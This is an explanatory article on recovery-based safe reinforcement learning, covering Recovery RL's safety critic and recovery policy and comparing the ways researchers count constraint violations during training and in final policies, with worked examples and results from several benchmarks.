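# Measuring constraint violations during training in recovery-based safe reinforcement learning

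## What is a recovery policy, and what counts as a violation?

Recovery-based safe reinforcement learning methods train a robot, or any other agent that learns by trial and error, while keeping accidents rare. The agent has two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. The task policy tries to do the job, and the recovery policy takes control when an accident looks likely and steers the agent back to a safer situation. The recovery policy is meant to reduce accidents during learning, so any evaluation of these methods depends on how researchers count accidents, and they do not all count the same thing.

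### Reinforcement learning with a constraint

Suppose a small robot starts in a corridor on the left side of a maze and has to reach a marked spot on the right without touching the walls. At every time step, the robot observes its state (here, its position), takes an action (a push in some direction) and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The reward could be minus the distance to the goal. An episode runs from the start until the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards. Reinforcement learning begins with a policy that chooses actions more or less at random and adjusts it over many episodes to increase the return.

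Nothing in that procedure stops the robot from hitting the walls. The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each hit, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to rely on this. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not provide for safety during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy.

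Their alternative is a second signal, the cost, which stays separate from the reward. In the simplest version the cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 on any other. The usual mathematical frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward. The constrained kind adds the cost and a limit on it. The learner then has to solve

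$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost budget, the total cost per episode that the designer will accept on average.

Because the limit applies only on average, a policy with a budget of 1 can incur no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 10 in the tenth. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) say in *RECREG* that this often makes the framework inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses. A more important limitation here, which Ray and colleagues point out, is that the formula defines which policies are acceptable but does not give a safe way to find one. A common solution method, the Lagrangian method, adds a cost penalty to the objective and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) note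 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that methods of this type eventually produce a safe policy but guarantee nothing about the policies that come before it.

### Recovery RL, step by step

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) presents the version of the idea that later work tends to build on or dispute. It changes the problem above slightly by limiting the estimated risk that the robot will ever violate the constraint, counted from the start of the episode, rather than the total cost. The goal is to find the highest return within that limit.

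Before the robot attempts the task, the designers collect offline data for pretraining, including deliberate violations. The data consists of recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action, the next state and the cost. For the maze, the researchers placed a simulated robot at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. This produced 10,000 transitions, 1,163 of which contained a violating state. The data only has to include examples of failure, preferably varied ones, and doesn't need any examples of success. Collecting it requires violating the constraint, but the researchers argue that this can be done under human supervision, which is better than letting the robot discover violations on its own.

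**The safety critic.** The offline data first train a safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of the discounted probability of a future violation. The researchers took this component from an earlier method, SQRL. The critic should satisfy a Bellman equation, a rule that ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

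If the robot is touching a wall, $c_t$ is 1, so the second term vanishes and the risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the expected risk one step later multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, which lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network until the two sides roughly agree on the recorded transitions. Over repeated updates, the signal from a collision spreads back to the moves that led to it.

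Because the risk value discounts future collisions, a danger threshold of 0.15 does not limit the robot's chance of hitting something to 15%. For the maze, Thananjeyan and colleagues used this threshold with $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ set to 0.5. A certain collision then has a risk of 0.5 if it is one step away, 0.25 at two steps, and 0.125 at three, so even a perfectly accurate critic would treat an unavoidable collision three steps away as safe. A one-in-five chance of a collision on the next step, with no danger after that, has a risk of 0.1 and would also pass. A larger discount factor gives earlier warning, but when the researchers raised it too far, high risk values spread across so much of the maze that the critic no longer separated safe places from unsafe ones.

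The recovery zone is the set of state-action pairs whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If that action and the current state form a pair outside the zone, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out an action from the recovery policy instead. The check comes before the move, so a robot right beside a wall can keep following its task policy as long as the proposed action takes it along the corridor and not into the wall.

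The recovery policy is trained only to minimize the safety critic's risk estimate, not to reach the goal. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two forms. The model-free form is a network that maps a state directly to a low-risk action. The model-based form learns to predict how the robot will move, simulates sequences of actions several steps ahead (15 in the maze), and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk. Both start training on the offline data.

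Recovery RL relabels actions in the task policy's training data. When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL stores the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. Suppose the task policy proposes "right", into a wall, and the recovery policy sends the robot left. Recovery RL records the action as "right", along with the robot's new position further left and the reward it received. The task policy can then learn that pushing at a wall moves the robot away from it and wastes time. If the data contained the executed action instead, the task policy would learn something about going left but nothing about its own proposal, and it might keep proposing "right" indefinitely. Without relabelling, the method rarely completed the task on which the researchers tested its components.

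Unlike the task policy, the safety critic and the recovery policy learn from the actions the robot executed, because a false record of which moves lead to walls would make the risk estimate wrong. The algorithm therefore keeps two stores of data, one with proposed actions and rewards for the task policy, and one with executed actions and costs for the safety critic and recovery policy. The second store starts with the offline data.

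Once the robot starts on the task, new experience goes into both stores, and training continues for the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic. The critic's estimate covers the two policies combined under the switching rule, because together they control the robot in the maze. In the researchers' tests, skipping pretraining did far more harm than freezing the recovery policy and critic after pretraining.

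Continued updating complicates the theory. Each time the critic or the recovery policy changes, the altered environment in which the task policy is learning changes too. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that standard results carry over if the critic and recovery policy stay fixed after pretraining, but their algorithm keeps updating them, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. Goodall and Belardinelli later proved safety and convergence results for a related scheme on problems small enough to list every state in a table.

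Without a guarantee, violations can slip through in two ways. The critic may fail to flag a dangerous action, or it may flag the action and the recovery policy may still fail to get the robot out. In the simulated maze the recovery policy was already in control in more than 80% of violations. On a physical robot avoiding obstacles by camera, it was in control in none of them, which points to the critic as the weak part there. (The split is a little unfair to the recovery policy, since a warning that comes too late counts as its failure.)

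### Other ways of stepping in

Several neighbouring methods differ from Recovery RL mainly in what happens after a dangerous proposal.

- In the method of Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, the second policy is a reset policy, which takes over when its own chance of undoing the proposed action looks too poor and then brings the agent all the way back to where it started, not merely to the nearest safe spot.
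- SQRL, the method of Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, has no second policy and instead filters several candidate actions from the task policy, dropping those above the risk threshold and taking the least risky one if none passes.
- SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, steps in only when the proposed action is riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a set margin, and it penalises the learner for triggering the backup so that the finished policy can run without one.

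SAILR's margin avoids a weakness of fixed thresholds. When every action in a state is dangerous, including the backup policy's, a fixed threshold switches control to the backup even though it cannot help. SAILR compares the learner's action with the backup's, so the learner keeps control in that case.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use Recovery RL's critic equation and nearly the same switch for a robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector. In their version, the recovery policy also takes over when the critic has seen too little data to support its estimate. The recovery policy does not learn online, because exploring so close to failure can break something. Instead, they trained it beforehand on 200 recoveries that a person steered by remote control. They also store the executed action for the task policy, without Recovery RL's relabelling.

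### Two meanings of "violation"

In Recovery RL, a violation ends the episode. If the robot touches a wall, for example, it goes back to the start and a new episode begins. Each episode therefore contains at most one violation, and the total over a training run is the number of episodes that ended in one. Srinivasan and colleagues treat failures the same way.

Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robots from Ray and colleagues, follows the other convention, in which each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and the episode continues. In their experiments, every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so a policy could average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still satisfy the constraint.

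A single trajectory shows how much the two conventions differ. Suppose the maze robot has 1,000 steps. At step 200 it drifts into a wall and scrapes along it for 12 steps. At step 640 it clips a corner and stays in contact for 3 steps, then drives to the end without further contact.

| | A violation ends the episode | Each unsafe step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the robot takes | 200 | 1,000 |
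| Recorded total | 1 violation | cost of 15 |
| Record of the corner at step 640 | none, the episode is over | 3 of the 15 |
| Verdict | failed episode | within a budget of 25 |

A person watching the robot would probably report a third number, two collisions, which neither convention records.

The conventions can also rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy hits a wall in half of its episodes and scrapes along it for 40 steps each time, while another grazes a wall for a single step in every episode. If a violation ends the episode, the first policy has half as many violations as the second and looks better. If each unsafe step counts as a violation, the first averages 20 per episode and the second averages 1, so the first looks far worse. Which ranking is right depends on the kind of accident. A vase shatters only once, so counting one event per episode is reasonable. When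 a robot presses against something delicate, the harm may depend on how long the contact lasts.

The design of the safety critic also depends on how violations are counted. The factor $(1-c_t)$ in the Bellman equation discards everything after the first violation, which makes sense only if the episode ends there. This factor keeps the critic's estimate between 0 and 1. In an environment where costs accumulate, an estimate of total future cost is not capped at 1, and a threshold like 0.15 on the probability of a first violation can't be converted into a budget like 25 unsafe steps.

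Ending the episode also changes the task policy's incentives. Wagener and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, with 0 in unsafe states, so an agent that violates the constraint can only lose reward. In the Recovery RL maze, however, the reward is minus the distance to the goal, and Thananjeyan and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a move to a resting state with zero reward. In principle, a collision therefore stops the negative rewards, and a learner trained only to maximize return could do better by crashing early than by wandering far from the goal. It is hard to tell how much this affected their results, but it is a reason for care when a comparison includes a baseline that ignores the constraint.

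Eysenbach and colleagues instead count manual resets. In their experiments, a simulated robot that runs off a cliff stays at the bottom while the episode continues, until the reset policy has failed a set number of times and the algorithm calls for a manual reset. This count is a useful measure of how often a person would have to intervene, but it doesn't measure the number of falls or unsafe steps.

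### Why violations during training matter

A collision in a simulator does almost no harm, so a researcher who plans to train a policy there before deploying it may reasonably care only about the finished policy. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be too crude for some problems, especially those involving people, and expected training to move into the real world. The release note for OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should learn to avoid accidents without first having them.

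On a physical robot, each violation can interrupt training or damage the hardware. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, it stops collecting experience and learning until someone wipes up the milk and puts the carton back. Their physical experiments used a surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms.

In their USB experiments, Shithil and Liu measure success on the final policy, over 50 trials, but count unsafe events, such as excessive force or entry into forbidden areas of the motherboard, over the whole three-hour training session. One of their baselines, a standard robot-learning system called SERL, has no recovery mechanism. Its final policies plugged in the connector in 71% of trials, but training produced an average of 56 unsafe events per session.

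## How are violations counted during learning and at convergence?

Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events throughout training. Researchers can also test how safe the policy is at convergence, when learning has levelled off. Each approach has several formulas, and the choice of formula can change which of two methods scores better.

Two invented training runs illustrate the differences. Each has 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, every unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the cost budget $d$ is 25 per episode. Run A has a cost of 25 in every episode, exactly the budget. Run B has a cost of 100 in each of the first 20 episodes, well over the budget, and a cost of 5 in each of the other 80, well under it.

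### Totals and rates

The simplest measure is the cumulative count, the total number of violations up to step $t$ of training:

$$N(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if step $i$ was unsafe and 0 otherwise. If a violation ends the episode, as in Recovery RL, $N(t)$ is the number of episodes that have ended in a violation. Run A finishes with 2,500 violations and Run B with 2,400, so B is slightly better. A plot of $N(t)$ also shows when the violations happened. A's curve rises in a straight line, while B's rises steeply at first and then nearly flattens.

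The count needs no budget and leaves nothing out, which makes it the closest of these measures to a repair bill. But it grows with the length of the run, so it can't fairly compare a run of one million steps with a run of two million. The cost rate corrects for this by dividing the total cost by the number of training steps $T$:

$$\rho_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} c_i$$

Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate for Safety Gym. Before then, some groups compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes in cost, while others counted unsafe states. Ray and colleagues call their choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened per step. The cost rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It is easy to check against the budget, because multiplying it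 by the episode length gives the average cost per episode. Run A has a cost rate of 0.025 and Run B has 0.024, so they average 25 and 24 per episode, and both meet the budget on average. Finally, the cost rate includes cost that stays below the budget. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, so a measure that ignores everything under the limit leaves out real accidents.

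They also admit two weaknesses of the cost rate. First, it hides oscillation. A Run C that alternated between episodes costing 0 and 50 would have a cost rate of 0.025, the same as Run A's, although half of its episodes would cost double the budget. Second, a long run can average away early harm. If Run B continued for another 900 episodes at a cost of 5 each, its cost rate would fall from 0.024 to 0.0069, although its total cost would rise from 2,400 to 6,900 and its first 20 episodes would be as bad as before.

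### Excess over the budget

A researcher who treats the budget as the limit of acceptable cost may want to count only the cost above it. The result then depends on when in the calculation the researcher sets negative differences (cost minus budget) to zero.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, clip the differences at each point in training. CRAX is a benchmark of simulated robots, partly descended from Safety Gym, that runs on graphics processors and is fast enough to make many repeated runs affordable. Its measure of cumulative violation is

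$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{T}\int_{0}^{T}\frac{\max\big(0,\;\hat C_t-d\big)}{d}\,dt$$

where $T$ is again the number of training steps and $\hat C_t$ is the episodic cost after $t$ of them. A value of 0.5 means that, averaged over training, the excess was half the budget. Run A never exceeds the budget and scores 0. Run B exceeds it by 75 in each of 20 episodes, which makes 1,500, and dividing by 100 episodes and by the budget of 25 gives 0.6. Run C scores 0.5, so this measure catches the oscillation that the cost rate missed. It doesn't fix the problem with long runs, though. The 900 extra episodes would cut B's score from 0.6 to 0.06.

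Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, add up the differences first and clip only the sum. Their constraint sets a minimum for something useful instead of a maximum for cost, but with the signs turned round the formula is

$$\text{Violation}(K)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-d)\Big)$$

where $C_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in round $k$. Now an episode below the budget can pay for one above it. Run B's 80 careful episodes save 20 each, or 1,600 in total, which more than covers the 1,500 of excess from the start. B scores 0, and so does A.

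Whether savings should offset violations depends on the kind of harm. If the constraint limits energy or money, using less in one week makes up for using too much in another. But avoiding collisions on Tuesday doesn't repair a vase broken on Monday. Offsetting also affects what theoretical bounds guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their total violation grows no faster than about $K^{3/4}$, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Because savings offset violations in this total, a method could satisfy the bound while still alternating between large violations and equally large savings.

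Some researchers split the excess into how often and how badly. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, a 2026 paper on a variant of the Lagrangian method, the violation rate is the share of training episodes over the budget, and the violation magnitude is the average excess in those episodes:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{N_{\text{over}}}{K},\qquad \text{magnitude}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{over}}}\sum_{k:\,C_k>d}(C_k-d)$$

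Run B has a rate of 20% and a magnitude of 75. Multiplying the two and dividing by the budget gives 0.6 again, so the rate and magnitude together contain all the information in the clipped excess and a little more.

*CSPO* (2026), which also proposes a constrained learning method, uses a similar measure called violation frequency. It is the share of training epochs (batches of experience between updates) whose average cost exceeds the budget, counted only after the first 30% of training. All of Run B's bad episodes fall within that first 30%, so B scores 0. A second measure, time to safety, records how long the algorithm takes to get back within the budget after exceeding it. Together, the two measures are suited to testing whether a method can stay within a budget once it has had time to learn. They are a poor guide to the harm done in training, since most of it often happens in the first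 30%.

### How long and how early

None of these formulas distinguishes 12 unsafe steps in a row from 12 scattered ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that long runs of unsafe steps are more harmful than occasional ones, and less useful for learning where the safe region ends. It proposes a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

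For each episode $\tau$, the researcher finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $m_\tau$, and divides it by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. The next step is to take the largest of these fractions in each rollout $D$, meaning the batch of episodes that the agent collects before an update. EMCC is the average of those maxima over many rollouts:

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MCC}_D\big]$$

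If the maze robot scrapes along a wall for 12 steps and later clips a corner for 3 in a 1,000-step episode, its fraction is 0.012, because the second, shorter contact isn't counted. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, so that safe behaviour late in training doesn't mask severe violations early on. They also average only the highest tenth of the rollout values to focus on the worst behaviour.

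Runs A and B can't be ranked by EMCC without more information. The fraction for one of B's early episodes is 0.1 if its 100 unsafe steps are consecutive, but 0.001 if no two are adjacent.

Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on seven tasks with three seeds each. Four of the tasks are versions of Circle2D, a small problem they designed, in which the agent has to get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone around it. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. CPO is designed to satisfy the constraint at every update, while WCSAC is a Lagrangian method that focuses on the worse half of possible outcomes. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so CPO explored more safely by this measure. But CPO's final policy had an average cost of 8.28, over the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had an average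 cost of 0.01.

The researchers draw a similar lesson from a task with a simulated point robot. SAC-Lag had almost twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lag (0.33 against 0.17) and a much higher final cost (182 against 75), but its EMCC in the last third was far lower (0.21 against 0.58). This comparison is less convincing because TRPO-Lag collected 20 episodes per rollout and SAC-Lag collected one, and the largest of 20 fractions will usually be bigger than a single fraction. Some of the gap may therefore come from rollout size. The Circle2D result is firmer because the same bias raises CPO's EMCC, yet CPO still had a lower EMCC than WCSAC while collecting ten episodes per rollout to WCSAC's one.

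A low EMCC doesn't mean a policy is safe. On three of the Circle2D versions, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC in the later part of training because it had settled on a short route straight through the forbidden zone. Its final cost was about 9, well over the limit. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading EMCC next to the cost curve.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report when the violations happened. Their method, KBSE, learns an estimate of danger during training and replaces a risky action with a nearby safe one. They give the point by which 90% of all training violations had occurred, as a share of the run:

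$$t_{90}=\frac{1}{T}\min\{t: N(t)\ge 0.9\,N(T)\}$$

Violations at a steady pace give 90%, which is Run A's score. Run B reaches the mark after episode 52, so it scores 52%.

Across their seven tasks, $t_{90}$ ranged from 7% for an inverted pendulum to 82% for a car on a hill. Majumdar and colleagues take this as a sign that violations fall significantly in the later stages. That is clearly right for the pendulum, but the car's 82% is close to what an even spread would give. $t_{90}$ also doesn't measure how many violations occurred. The pendulum had 24 in total, while a simulated four-legged robot had 105,113 and a $t_{90}$ of 53%. The researchers don't report training violations for the baselines, so these numbers can't show whether KBSE reduced them.

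### The finished policy

At convergence, the usual measure is the final episodic cost, the average cost of an episode under the final policy:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{final}})\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} C_j$$

The $M$ episodes can be separate test episodes or the last episodes of training. Ray and colleagues subtract the budget and clip the result at zero, so every policy within the budget gets the same score. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 test episodes, while Eckel and colleagues use 100 for Circle2D but only 10 for their larger tasks, where a single episode's cost could easily shift the average.

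Run A ends at 25 and Run B at 5, and neither number reflects the first 20 episodes. A very small difference in final cost can also decide whether a policy is labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost is below 25. On the easiest level of their Point Goal task, a Lagrangian method with a final cost of 24.9 passes and another method with 25.1 fails.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Which looks safer |
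|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count | 2,500 | 2,400 | B |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.024 | B |
| Excess clipped at each episode, as a share of the budget | 0 | 0.6 | A |
| Excess clipped after summing | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Share of episodes over the budget | 0% | 20% | A |
| The same, without the first 30% of training | 0% | 0% | tie |
| Time by which 90% of violations have occurred | 90% | 52% | B |
| Final episodic cost | 25 | 5 | B |

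If the harm is gradual wear, B is slightly better, as the total suggests. But if 100 unsafe steps in one episode can wreck the robot, A is much better, and B might never have reached its careful phase. The cumulative count is the natural choice for methods like Recovery RL, which end the episode at the first violation and have no budget of 25 to exceed, because it measures what they were built to address, the number of accidents while the agent learned.

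### Why training and final figures differ

The cost rate can be much higher over training than at convergence. When Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, reran Recovery RL on the Stabilization task, its cost rate was 16.63% over training and 0.10% at convergence.

The most obvious cause of violations is that an agent that starts without knowing what is dangerous has to find out. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example, a theoretical algorithm whose policies may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase. After that phase, every policy is safe with high probability, so the bound on the cumulative violation doesn't grow with further training. A test at the end of training would miss the violations because they all occur at the beginning. Recovery RL tries to use offline data to learn what is dangerous before online training begins.

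Eckel and colleagues compared three algorithms that store past experience with two that don't. On all three of their larger tasks, each algorithm with a store had a higher cost rate than both algorithms without one. The stretches of unsafe steps got shorter over training for the algorithms without a store and showed no clear trend for the others. Ray and colleagues had expected algorithms without a store to do badly on violations during training, because they must keep having accidents in order to learn from them. With three seeds and five algorithms that differ in many ways, the results are weak evidence against storing experience as such, but they do show that violations don't necessarily fade as an agent gains experience.

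Exploration noise is another cause. During training, most of these algorithms randomly vary the policy's chosen action to find better ones. A robot whose chosen path runs close to a wall will sometimes hit it because of this noise alone. Researchers often turn the noise off for tests, and the same policy then passes the wall without touching it. Some algorithms also begin with a period of entirely random actions, which in the experiments of Eckel and colleagues lasted 5,000 of one million steps on Circle2D and 50,000 of ten million on the larger tasks.

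Lagrangian methods have a further reason to overshoot, because they increase the penalty's weight only after the agent exceeds the cost budget. In the CRAX experiments, the standard Lagrangian method started with a weight of zero, so the agent first learned as if there were no constraint. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) instead proposes an update that leads from one safe policy to another with high probability, so that a user can stop training at any moment and still have a safe policy. That would close much of the gap, but the guarantee requires a safe starting policy and enough episodes to estimate each update well, and "safe" refers only to the average cost.

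The choice of checkpoint can widen the gap. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy, and researchers usually save many. Run C's last episode has a cost of either 0 or 50, depending on whether training stops after an odd or an even episode. A researcher who picks the safest checkpoint will report 0, and one who averages the last ten episodes will report 25. The average better describes the policy's behavior at the end of training. A researcher who intends to deploy the selected checkpoint can fairly report its own cost, but only after a fresh test, because a policy chosen for a low cost may have scored well by chance.

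For recovery methods, the final figure also depends on whether the recovery policy is still on. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a related method, PS2-RL. It uses a backup policy to work out which actions leave a way back to safety, and a final layer moves each proposed action to the nearest permitted one. Their simulated quadrotor had to stay under a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres. With the layer on, all 1,000 test episodes were safe for each of ten seeds. When they removed the layer after training, the share of safe episodes fell to 0%. When they trained without the layer and added it only afterwards, the share was again 100%, but the quadrotor followed the loop 41–45% less accurately.

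Recovery RL's task policy may similarly depend on the recovery policy. Relabelling can teach the task policy that pushing at a wall is harmless, which is true only while the recovery policy can intervene. SAILR's learner, by contrast, is meant to work without intervention. A final violation count for one of these methods means little unless the researchers say which policies were in control during the test.

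### Evidence from CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that final results can fail to show what happened in training. They trained each method with ten seeds for 500 million steps and calculated CumViol for four of the methods on the easiest level of eight tasks. Two of the four, PPOLag and PPOPID, are Lagrangian methods, and PPOPID adjusts the penalty's weight with a controller meant to reduce overshoot. P3O increases a penalty while the cost is over the budget, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy.

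In Humanoid Velocity, a simulated human figure has to move forward without going faster than 1.41 metres per second. An algorithm that ignores the constraint ends with a cost of 1,153 per episode. All four constrained methods finish below the budget of 25, but three of them exceed it during training.

| Method on Humanoid Velocity | Final return | Final cost | Over the budget during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
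| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | yes, but less than PPOLag |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | yes, by more than the full budget on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | no |

P3O finishes within the cost budget, although its excess averaged more than 25 per episode over the whole of training. Of the two Lagrangian methods, PPOLag has a lower final cost than PPOPID but violated the constraint more during training, so their order depends on the stage measured. FOCOPS violated the constraint least, but it barely learned the task, and an agent that hardly moves stays under the speed limit. Two methods that Tomilin and colleagues left out of the CumViol comparison finished over the budget on this task, CRPO slightly (29.0) and PPOSauté by a wide margin (480.5).

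PPOPID violated the constraint less than PPOLag on every task where either violated it, although their final results were close. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. On Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods clearly exceeded the budget in training. Tomilin and colleagues say this happens because the agent first has to discover which behaviours are unsafe.

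On two other tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, no method ever went over the budget. A score of zero is informative only if an unconstrained agent would have scored higher, and on these tasks an algorithm that ignored the constraint also finished within the budget.

Ray and colleagues had earlier found a milder reversal. Averaged over 18 Safety Gym environments, TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a smaller violation than PPO-Lagrangian (1.8% of the unconstrained algorithm's, against 2.6%) but had a higher cost rate over training (26.5% of the unconstrained algorithm's, against 24.5%). With three seeds per environment, differences this small could be due to chance.

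None of the methods in the CRAX comparison has a recovery policy, so these results can't show whether recovery reduces violations. They do cover the kind of baseline that recovery methods are usually compared against. Lagrangian methods often exceed the budget for a while before ending up within it, so comparing only final policies would miss any advantage a recovery method had during training.

### Training experience or test episodes

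Ray and colleagues insist that a measure of safety during training should cover all of the agent's experience, not only its behaviour in separate tests. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the current policy's cost at each training episode on separate evaluation trajectories, because its constraint limits the expected cost and a single training episode gives a very noisy estimate of it.

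Test episodes estimate a policy's expected cost, which is the right quantity for a theorem about expected cost, but they don't count the accidents in training. Tests run without exploration noise will tend to understate that number, and on a physical robot they would cause additional accidents. Liu and colleagues also count violations only under the current policy. In each round, they count those in one episode and leave out two extra trajectories for every step of it, each of which ends in a random action. With ten-step episodes, that makes 20 uncounted trajectories for each counted one. They state this openly, but their bound on violations doesn't cover most of what the agent does.

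CRAX is less clear about whether CumViol counts violations during training or in separate evaluations. In defining it, Tomilin and colleagues call $\hat C_t$ the "evaluated episodic cost", which suggests separate evaluations, and they do use 128 evaluation episodes for the final policy. But they also say that they computed CumViol from the training curves, and that the costs they report are episode sums from the training rollouts, logged every million steps. CumViol therefore probably reflects training experience, as Ray and colleagues would want.

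Even then, it may miss some violations. A million steps is 1,000 episodes of the length used in Runs A to C. If each logged value is an average over the episodes since the previous one, clipping happens after averaging, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the same interval. Run C, whose costs alternate between 0 and 50, would then be logged as a constant 25 and score 0 instead of 0.5.

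## How are return and violations reported together?

A count of violations over all of training doesn't measure whether the agent learned its task. A robot that never moves in the maze never touches a wall, so its count stays at zero. Return alone doesn't show how often the agent violates constraints, since a robot that ignores the walls may learn the quickest route to the goal and earn a high return while hitting something in half its episodes.

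Some published agents resemble the motionless one, with few violations and little return. On the six Safety Gym tasks with Doggo, a four-legged robot, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian ended with a return of 0.0 on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. Its final violation was only 2% of PPO's, which looks excellent without the return. Recovery methods can have the same problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) combined Recovery RL's correction mechanism with a task policy trained by SAC, a standard algorithm, and tested the pair on a Doggo task. The violation rate was 0 and the average return 0.751. With the paper's own correction mechanism, the violation rate was 0.002 and the return 13.285, so a table of violation rates alone would rank Recovery RL first despite its much lower return.

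Averages can also obscure passive episodes. On the hardest of three driving tasks in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a Lagrangian method with extra signals from a vision-language model had a violation rate of 26.0%, compared with 39.2% for the plain Lagrangian method. But 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the plain method, so part of the improvement may come from cars that barely drove. The researchers also cite a correlation of −0.995 between return and cost over 36 runs as a sign of reduced movement. This seems to be a mistake, because a negative correlation means runs with lower cost had higher return.

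### Two curves side by side

The simplest way to report return and violations together is to plot both against training steps, with return in one panel and cumulative violations in the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) does this for half a million steps and ten seeds, showing the mean and standard error for each curve. Ray and colleagues use three panels, for return, episodic cost and cost rate, and draw a dashed line at the budget.

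Paired curves show return and violations in their own units, so readers can see when learning and violations happened without deciding how much return a violation is worth. Without that weighting, however, readers can't use the curves to rank two methods when one has higher return and the other has fewer violations. It is also awkward to find a policy's return after, say, its fiftieth violation, because the reader has to find the training step in one panel and look up the return at that step in the other.

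Averaging each panel over seeds loses more information. Suppose five of ten runs learn the task with many violations, while the other five stay still and have none. The averages then make the method look fairly good at the task and fairly safe, although no single run was both.

The return panel is useful only if it plots the same quantity for every method. In the driving experiments, one method's training return included a bonus that the other method did not receive, and the researchers warn readers not to compare the two curves.

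Tomilin and colleagues summarize each curve with a single number, using reward efficiency for return and a cumulative measure for violations. Reward efficiency is higher when a method learns faster. They scale it by the best final return that any compared method reached on the task, so adding a stronger method to the comparison can lower the other methods' scores. P3O had the highest mean efficiency (0.59) but also the worst violations during training, so the two numbers, like the two curves, don't show which method to choose.

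### Return against violations

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) left out the step axis and plotted return on the vertical axis against total violations on the horizontal one. They called this relationship their main criterion. They also removed the "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step the robot stays up, from their walking tasks. With the bonus, return would have partly measured safety.

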